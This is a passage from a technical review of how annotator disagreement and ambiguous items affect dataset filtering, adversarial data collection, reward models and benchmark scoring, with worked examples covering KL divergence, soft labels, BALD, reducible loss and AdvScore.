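Zhang and colleagues also tested two published reward models trained on parts of HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, one was less certain about the contested pair 49% of the time and the other 40%. This is weak evidence about agreement filtering, because the published models also differed in size and other training data, and the models trained on unfiltered votes did no better than guessing either.

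Several other papers make a case for filtering. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated inconsistent preferences and found that they made reward models choose worse responses, so it suggests removing ambiguous samples. But the simulation had one true reward function and tested the models on clean data, so all disagreement was noise by design and removing it could only help.

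*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a small language model to label preferences for training a larger one. With OPT models, training on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about raised the average score from 66.7% to 70.0%, while training on human labels gave 65.7%. But a small model's confidence is only a rough stand-in for human agreement, and the average score can rise even if the larger model becomes overconfident about contested pairs.

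*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) filtered preference pairs by checking their labels against two reward models, and reversed some of them. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals, compared with 69% and 57% when an older reward model did the filtering. These results are good evidence that the filter corrected labels, but they do not measure how confident a reward model becomes after training on the filtered data.

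None of these papers compares confidence on contested pairs after training with and without an agreement filter. HelpSteer2 would allow that comparison, since Zhang and colleagues have released the individual votes, including those on samples the original release left out. Researchers could train the same reward model on equal-sized samples from the filtered and full versions and test both on pairs with many more votes.

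## Ways to find model errors without skewing the sample

A dataset builder who sees one label and one model answer cannot tell an ambiguous item from a model error. Most remedies therefore require more information about each item, from more people or more models. Others change the task so that ambiguity no longer counts as an error.

### Ranking items by KL divergence

Li and Michael's objective subtracts the entropy of people's labels from the model's loss, which leaves the KL divergence between the distribution of those labels and the model's predictions. A dataset builder can apply this objective to a list of candidate items by collecting several labels for each and keeping the items with the highest divergence. The table compares four items, each with two possible labels.

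| Annotators' split | Model's probabilities | Chance that an annotator disagrees with the model | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| 95 to 5 | 40 to 60 | 95% | 1.29 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 95 to 5 | 60 to 40 | 5% | 0.77 bits | 0.48 bits |
| 50 to 50 | 98 to 2 | 50% | 2.84 bits | 1.84 bits |

A disagreement search would keep the item in the top row half the time, while a ranking by KL divergence puts it last. The ranking also finds the 95-to-5 item, which a disagreement search would usually miss because the model picks the popular label, though it is far too unsure.

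The item in the bottom row ranks first even though it is ambiguous. The model is wrong about it because it assigns almost all its probability to an answer that half of people reject. The item can help correct this error only if the dataset records how people's answers split, instead of a single gold label.

The main difficulty is estimating the entropy, because a small sample of labels makes people look more unanimous than they are. If people are evenly split on an item, three labels will all match 25% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 0.92 bits. The average estimate is 0.69 bits, but the true value is 1, so a model that predicts the even split perfectly would seem to be off by 0.31 bits on average. The average error falls to 0.17 bits with five labels and 0.04 with 20.

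These averages understate the problem because the builder keeps the items with the highest estimates. In the pool of 1,000 items, about 25 of the 100 evenly split ones would get three matching labels and look like 1-bit errors, even if the model predicted every split perfectly. That is more than the 18 real errors made by a model that gets 2% of the 900 clear items wrong.

Several studies suggest that about 20 labels per item are enough for most purposes. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) had 1,000 crowd workers label 180 items and found that labels from 20 workers gave a good estimate of the full distribution. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far annotators divide into opposing camps, also found only marginal gains beyond 20. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained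 NLI models on distributions estimated from 3 to 100 labels per item. About ten labels were enough to bring a model's predictions close to people's, but teaching it which items people disagree about took 20 to 50.

Collecting 20 labels for each of the 1,000 items in the pool would take 20,000 labels. A builder could instead collect one label per item and request 20 more only where the model disagrees with it. If the model had a 10% error rate, it would disagree with the first label on 140 items, and the total would be 3,800 labels. The 20 labels have to exclude the first one, which is biased against the model because the item was selected for that disagreement.

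A cheaper ranking uses the model's entropy instead of people's. *ActiveLab* (2023) describes one, Active Label Cleaning, which scores an item by the model's loss on the existing labels minus the entropy of the model's prediction. This works if the model's predictions are uncertain on ambiguous items, and the item in the top row still scores zero. But the overconfident prediction in the bottom row scores 2.7 bits, while the 95-to-5 item that the model gets wrong scores only 0.3. The ranking therefore favors ambiguous items whenever the model is overconfident about them.

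### Keeping and reweighting what the filter rejects

The simplest way to undo an agreement filter is to publish the rejected items along with every individual label. Other researchers can then apply a stricter filter, a looser one or none, and the dataset builder has already paid for the data.

If the rejected items no longer exist, researchers can try to compensate by weighting each kept item by one divided by its chance of passing. This method is common in active learning, where a model chooses which items people label. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that the correct weights remove the selection bias from an estimate of a model's error rate, but add variance. The table shows how quickly the variance grows for the 100 evenly split items in the pool.

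| Agreement required | Chance of passing | Weight of each survivor | Estimated number of evenly split items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 25% | 4 | 100, give or take 17 |
| Five of five | 6.25% | 16 | 100, give or take 39 |
| Ten of ten | 0.2% | 512 | 100, give or take 226 |

If the filter requires ten matching labels, there is an 82% chance that no evenly split item survives, which makes the estimate zero. If one survives, it counts as 512 items, and the estimate of how a model handles ambiguity depends entirely on that one sentence pair.

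Calculating the weights also requires knowing each item's chance of passing. An evenly split item that passes has only matching labels, so those labels make its chance of passing look like 100%, and its weight would be 1. Researchers would need new labels to discover that its weight should be 16. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) avoids this problem by setting the selection chances itself, before anyone labels the items. According to the paper, badly chosen weights can greatly increase the number of labels needed.

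Reweighting cannot undo a disagreement search, because the search never selects items the model gets right. Suppose the model gets 90 of the 900 clear items wrong. Giving each of those a weight of 10 produces the right total, but it counts 90 mistakes ten times each and still leaves out the 810 clear items the model gets right. The labels are also a problem, since none of the surviving ambiguous items has the adversary's answer as its label.

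A builder can prevent this by also keeping a random sample of the items on which the model and the annotator agree. In the same pool, a 5% sample would add 43 items to the 140 disagreements. Giving each of those 43 items a weight of 20 would make the dataset represent the whole pool, including the ambiguous items whose label matches the model's answer.

Corrective weights are more useful for testing models than for training them. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives such weights and finds that they usually improve the estimate of a model's error. But when a neural network is trained on relatively little data, the uncorrected bias can help it generalize. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a thesis, also supports earlier doubts about weighting in deep learning. One likely reason is that a large network can fit almost every training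 label, so its loss on each item approaches zero whatever the weights are.

### Training and scoring on label distributions

Another remedy is to replace the gold label with the label distribution, which researchers call a soft label. For the parachute item, the training target becomes 50% entailment and 50% neutral, and a model that predicts those shares gets a perfect score.

In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) asked how much of the benefit requires new labels. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI with one label per item and tested it on 500 ChaosNLI items from each dataset. They tried temperature scaling, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number to make every prediction less confident. In a separate run, they replaced 10,000 singly labeled training items with 1,000 ChaosNLI items that had ten labels each, which kept the total number of labels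 the same. The table gives accuracy against the majority label among ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item, and KL divergence in nats.

| Model | SNLI: KL divergence | SNLI: accuracy | MultiNLI: KL divergence | MultiNLI: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 0.548 | 71.0% | 0.799 | 60.4% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.281 | 71.0% | 0.324 | 60.4% |
| With 1,000 items labeled ten times | 0.203 | 74.0% | 0.179 | 69.0% |

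Temperature scaling cut the KL divergence by about half on SNLI and by more on MultiNLI. It could not change the accuracy, because it never changes which label has the highest probability. It also left the model with no confident predictions, even on clear items. Other kinds of smoothing gave similar results, and on SNLI the divergence fell further when smoothing raised the model's average entropy above people's. A low average divergence is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes ambiguous items from clear ones.

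The items with ten labels improved both measures, though part of the gain may come from the choice of data. ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI items all split their original annotators three to two, so the model may have learned to expect disagreement and become too unsure about ordinary items. Its accuracy on MultiNLI against the original gold labels fell from 67.0% to 64.6%. When Zhang, Gong and Choi reduced the budget to 15,000 labels, accuracy against SNLI's original labels fell from 66.8% to 62.4%, perhaps because the model saw fewer distinct examples.

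Kohli tested smoothing more thoroughly, using the smoothed labels as training targets. With three labels and a smoothing strength of 0.3, every target becomes 80% for the gold label and 10% for each of the others. The model's uncertainty followed annotators' disagreement no better at any of the five strengths than with ordinary labels. The correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, while training on soft labels made from all 100 labels raised it to 0.64. The strongest smoothing did slightly better than soft labels on the most ambiguous third of items, with a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167, but much worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121).

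Measuring calibration against majority labels can hide this improvement because it makes a model that matches people look underconfident. On that measure, Kohli's soft-label model had an error of 0.098, compared with 0.036 for the model trained on single labels.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, where they trained small classifiers on fixed representations from larger models. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on judgments of politeness and 32% on hard-to-classify photographs. The abstract gives 32% as the average, but the average of these figures is 20%. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on ChaosNLI and did not change noticeably on the other datasets. The politeness data had fewer than seven labels per item, so soft labels can help even when each item has few labels.

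The number of labels is still the main cost, and some researchers reduce it by modeling annotators individually. Wang and Plank (2023), in *ACTOR*, gave a model a separate output for each annotator and let it choose what to label next. The model performed about as well as one trained on all the labels, with up to 70% less annotation budget. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that scores systems on predicting both the label distribution and each annotator's own label. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted large language models with examples to predict individual labels, and found that combining these predictions gave competitive label distributions.

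Soft labels also preserve careless answers. If annotators get a clear item wrong 8% of the time, its label distribution is 92 to 8, with an entropy of 0.40 bits, and a model that learns this distribution perfectly will give the correct label too low a probability. Builders still need to screen annotators with near-unanimous test items, as Nie, Zhou and Bansal did.

### Adding naturalistic data

In Li and Michael's experiment, adding naturalistic data removed the extra overconfidence of the adversarially trained model. This is the easiest remedy for training because large naturalistic datasets already exist, but the minimum amount needed is unknown. Li and Michael used a combined training set that was 85% naturalistic and did not test smaller shares.

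Mixing naturalistic data into an adversarial set reduces the excess of ambiguous items faster than it corrects their labels. Suppose 36% of the adversarial set is ambiguous, as in the earlier example with a 10% error rate, and 10% of the naturalistic data is. If 85% of the mixture is naturalistic, only 14% of it is ambiguous. But if people split evenly between two answers on every ambiguous item and the adversary always gave the same one, the other answer would appear on only 31% of the ambiguous items in the mixture, rather than half. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, it would appear on 11%.

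Zhang, Gong and Choi's results with 1,000 items suggest that a small amount of well-chosen data can change a model's confidence considerably, although each item had ten labels. A direct test would train models on the same adversarial data mixed with 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% naturalistic data, keep the total size constant, and compare the models' KL divergence on new items that each have many labels.

Mixing adversarial items with other items helps less in a test set. A combined score can hide a weakness that the adversarial items would reveal, and their skewed labels still affect it. Reporting a separate score for each kind of item avoids the first problem.

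### Making ambiguity part of the task

A benchmark can also require every reasonable answer. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked workers to find all the plausible answers in Wikipedia to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When a question had several answers, workers rewrote it once for each. One question was when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so the rewritten questions specify the premiere or the general release.

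In the development set, 51% of questions had more than one answer, as did 56% in the test set, although the builders of the original dataset had assumed that each question had only one. Min and colleagues think the test set's share was higher because the builders had included more difficult questions in it. If so, choosing difficult questions brought in more ambiguous ones even without an adversary model.

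People still disagree under this approach. Two workers' answer lists had an F1 score of 60.8 when compared with each other. F1 is 100 for identical lists and falls when either list has answers the other lacks. A validator therefore combined or corrected the lists, and the results scored 89.0 against the researchers' own lists. A typical test question cost $1.65, with $0.75 for each of the two workers' lists and $0.15 for validation.

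The task was hard for models of the time. The best system scored 35.9 on the test set and 26.0 on the questions with several answers, mostly because it left answers out. A classifier that saw only the question could tell whether it was ambiguous 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. Many second readings became apparent only after someone looked up the facts, which suggests that a validator who just reads an item will miss them too.

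Later datasets require different responses to ambiguity. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2023), in *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions*, worked on ASQA, where the model must write one long answer covering all the readings. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions for which the model should ask the user what they meant. Asking suits a chatbot better than giving a long list of answers, but it is harder to score. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) scores clarifying questions only when the ambiguity depends on knowledge of the subject. For a question like "Who won?", the reference reply is a generic request for more context, so comparing a model's reply with it reveals little.

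Adding "ambiguous" as a label is simpler than listing an item's possible readings, but people can disagree about which items are ambiguous. Williams and colleagues' two experts rarely marked the same items as ambiguous, and Dentan and colleagues dropped a similar label because it caused most of their disagreements. With a list of readings, a validator can accept or reject each one.

If the purpose is prescriptive, the builder can remove ambiguity by tightening the guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues did. For example, a rule could reserve "entailment" for hypotheses that are true on every reasonable reading, which would make the parachute item neutral. The builder could then use a disagreement search to look for violations of the rule. But the rule works only if annotators notice the second reading, and someone who pictures only a skydiver will still choose entailment.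 The rule also changes what the test measures, because a model that handles ordinary language well would have to learn the rule too.

### Selecting what a model can still learn

Two selection rules from research on efficient training try to separate mistakes that a model could correct from uncertainty that no model could remove. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It considers many versions of a model that all fit the data so far, and scores an unlabeled item by

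H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]]

Here D is the data and θ stands for the settings of one version of the model. The first term is the entropy of the versions' average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their individual predictions.

If every version predicts 50% entailment and 50% neutral for the parachute item, the average prediction and each version's own prediction both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is zero. If half of the versions give entailment 95% for another item and the other half give it 5%, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each version's own entropy is only 0.29, so the score is 0.71. A label for this second item would show which versions are wrong. A method that uses only the entropy of the average prediction would rank the two items equally, and Houlsby and colleagues note that such methods keep returning to regions where the labels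 are noisy.

BALD fails if the versions are overconfident. If half of them give the parachute item 98% entailment and the other half give it 98% neutral, the item scores 0.86 and looks very informative. BALD also never compares predictions with a label, so it can't find a clear mistake that all the versions make with the same confidence, which is the kind of mistake adversarial collection is supposed to find.

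Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, do use the label. They train a second model on separate data and score each item by

L[y | x; D_t] − L[y | x; D_ho]

L is the loss on the item's label, D_t is the data the main model has trained on so far, and D_ho is the separate holdout data. The difference, called the reducible holdout loss, estimates how much of the loss further training could remove.

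If the main model assigns 60% probability to a clear item's label and the holdout model assigns 95%, their losses are 0.74 and 0.07 bits, so the score is 0.66 bits. On the parachute item, both models ideally have a loss of 1 bit, so the score is zero. A wrong label that both models consider 2% likely also scores zero, although each model's loss is 5.6 bits. This score resembles Li and Michael's correction but uses a second model's loss instead of the entropy of people's labels, so it needs only one label per item.

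To test selection by reducible loss, Mindermann and colleagues gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 random labels. Training on the highest-loss images in each batch reached a final accuracy of 28%, compared with 85% for randomly chosen images and 91% for those with the highest reducible loss. Without the added noise, selecting by loss reached 90%, random selection 87% and reducible loss 91%. Selecting by loss also did badly when they added ambiguous images. On a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web, selecting by reducible loss trained models in 18 times fewer steps on average than random selection and reached about 2 points higher accuracy.

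The holdout model can be small and fairly weak. For the clothing pictures, it was trained on a tenth of the data and was only 62% accurate. But a weak holdout model is a problem for finding model errors. In one Adversarial NLI item, someone "laid waste to" a journalist. If neither model has learned the idiom, both have a high loss, so the difference between their losses is near zero and the rule treats a hard item with one correct answer as noise. Mindermann and colleagues say that the rule creates its own selection bias and could favor or neglect minority groups in the data. The rule is better suited to choosing training data than to building a test of rare skills.

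### A different meaning of "ambiguous"

Dataset cartography also sorts items by how a model learns them. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded the probability that a model gave to each item's gold label after every pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities is the item's "confidence", and their standard deviation is its "variability". They call an item "ambiguous" if its probability varied widely between passes, which can be confusing because people may still agree on the item's label.

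Suppose the model gives the parachute item's gold label a probability of 50% after each of five passes. The variability is zero, so the item is not ambiguous in this sense, even though it divides people evenly. A clear item that the model took a while to learn, with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 95%, has a variability of 0.33 and does count as ambiguous.

These unstable items are valuable for training. RoBERTa scored 87.6% on a separate test of pronoun resolution after training on the most variable third of WinoGrande, compared with 86.0% after training on all of it. On SNLI, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that human agreement was closely related to confidence, and that variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known. The WinoGrande result is therefore not good evidence that disputed items make good training data.

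Disputed items therefore tend to have low confidence, as do many label errors. The researchers trained a simple classifier to flag suspicious items by their confidence, then checked 50 flagged items from each of two datasets. In WinoGrande, 67% were mislabeled or ambiguous to people, and in SNLI 76% were. A builder can look for disputed items among those with low confidence, then collect more labels to separate them from the errors.

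### Scoring a finished dataset

The remedies so far act on individual items or labels. AdvScore, from *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, rates a whole dataset by how much better skilled people do on it than skilled models, and is meant to mark down badly written questions. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each person or model and the properties of each question together:

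P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

β is the skill of whoever answers and θ is the difficulty of the question. γ, the question's discriminability, measures how much skill helps. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where Atlanta and Tbilisi are both reasonable, γ should be close to zero and everyone's chance close to 50%. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

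μ is the gap between the probabilities that skilled people and skilled models answer correctly, δ is the amount of disagreement among the most skilled people, and κ is a bonus for discriminability that works out to 1 − e^(−γ). The dataset's score is the average over its questions.

Suppose people are one unit more skilled than models, and a question's difficulty equals the models' skill. With a γ of 2, people have an 88% chance of answering correctly and models have a 50% chance, so the score before the discount for disagreement is 0.38 × 1.86, or 0.71. With a γ of 0.1, the gap shrinks to 2.5 points and the score to 0.03. The smaller gap accounts for almost all of the ambiguous question's lost score. The discount hardly affects that question, because δ measures differences between the fitted probabilities, which are all near 50%. The discount can remove at most a third of any question's score.

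The researchers compared four datasets using the answers of people and ten models released up to 2024.

| Dataset | Gap between people and models | Disagreement among experts | Discriminability bonus | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

FM2 and Bamboogle were designed to be difficult for models, but models did better than people on both, so the datasets were no longer adversarial. Both had negative scores from 2022 onward. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. The score for AdvQA, which the researchers built themselves, fell the least, but newer models might have erased its lead.

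AdvQA's quality also depended on a lot of human checking. Crowd workers often wrote ambiguous questions in early trials, so the researchers recruited experienced trivia writers. Editors and expert players then cut the set from 399 questions to 182. The researchers calculated AdvScore only after this filtering, so a high score cannot show that the metric alone would have found the ambiguous questions.

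AdvScore can also reward an ambiguous question if people and models tend to read it differently. Suppose most trivia players give the answer in the key and most models give another reasonable answer. The players would appear more skilled, and the gap between them and the models would be large, even though the models had made no mistake. Asking the players whether the models' answer is also acceptable would reveal this, but the formula uses only whether each answer matched the key.
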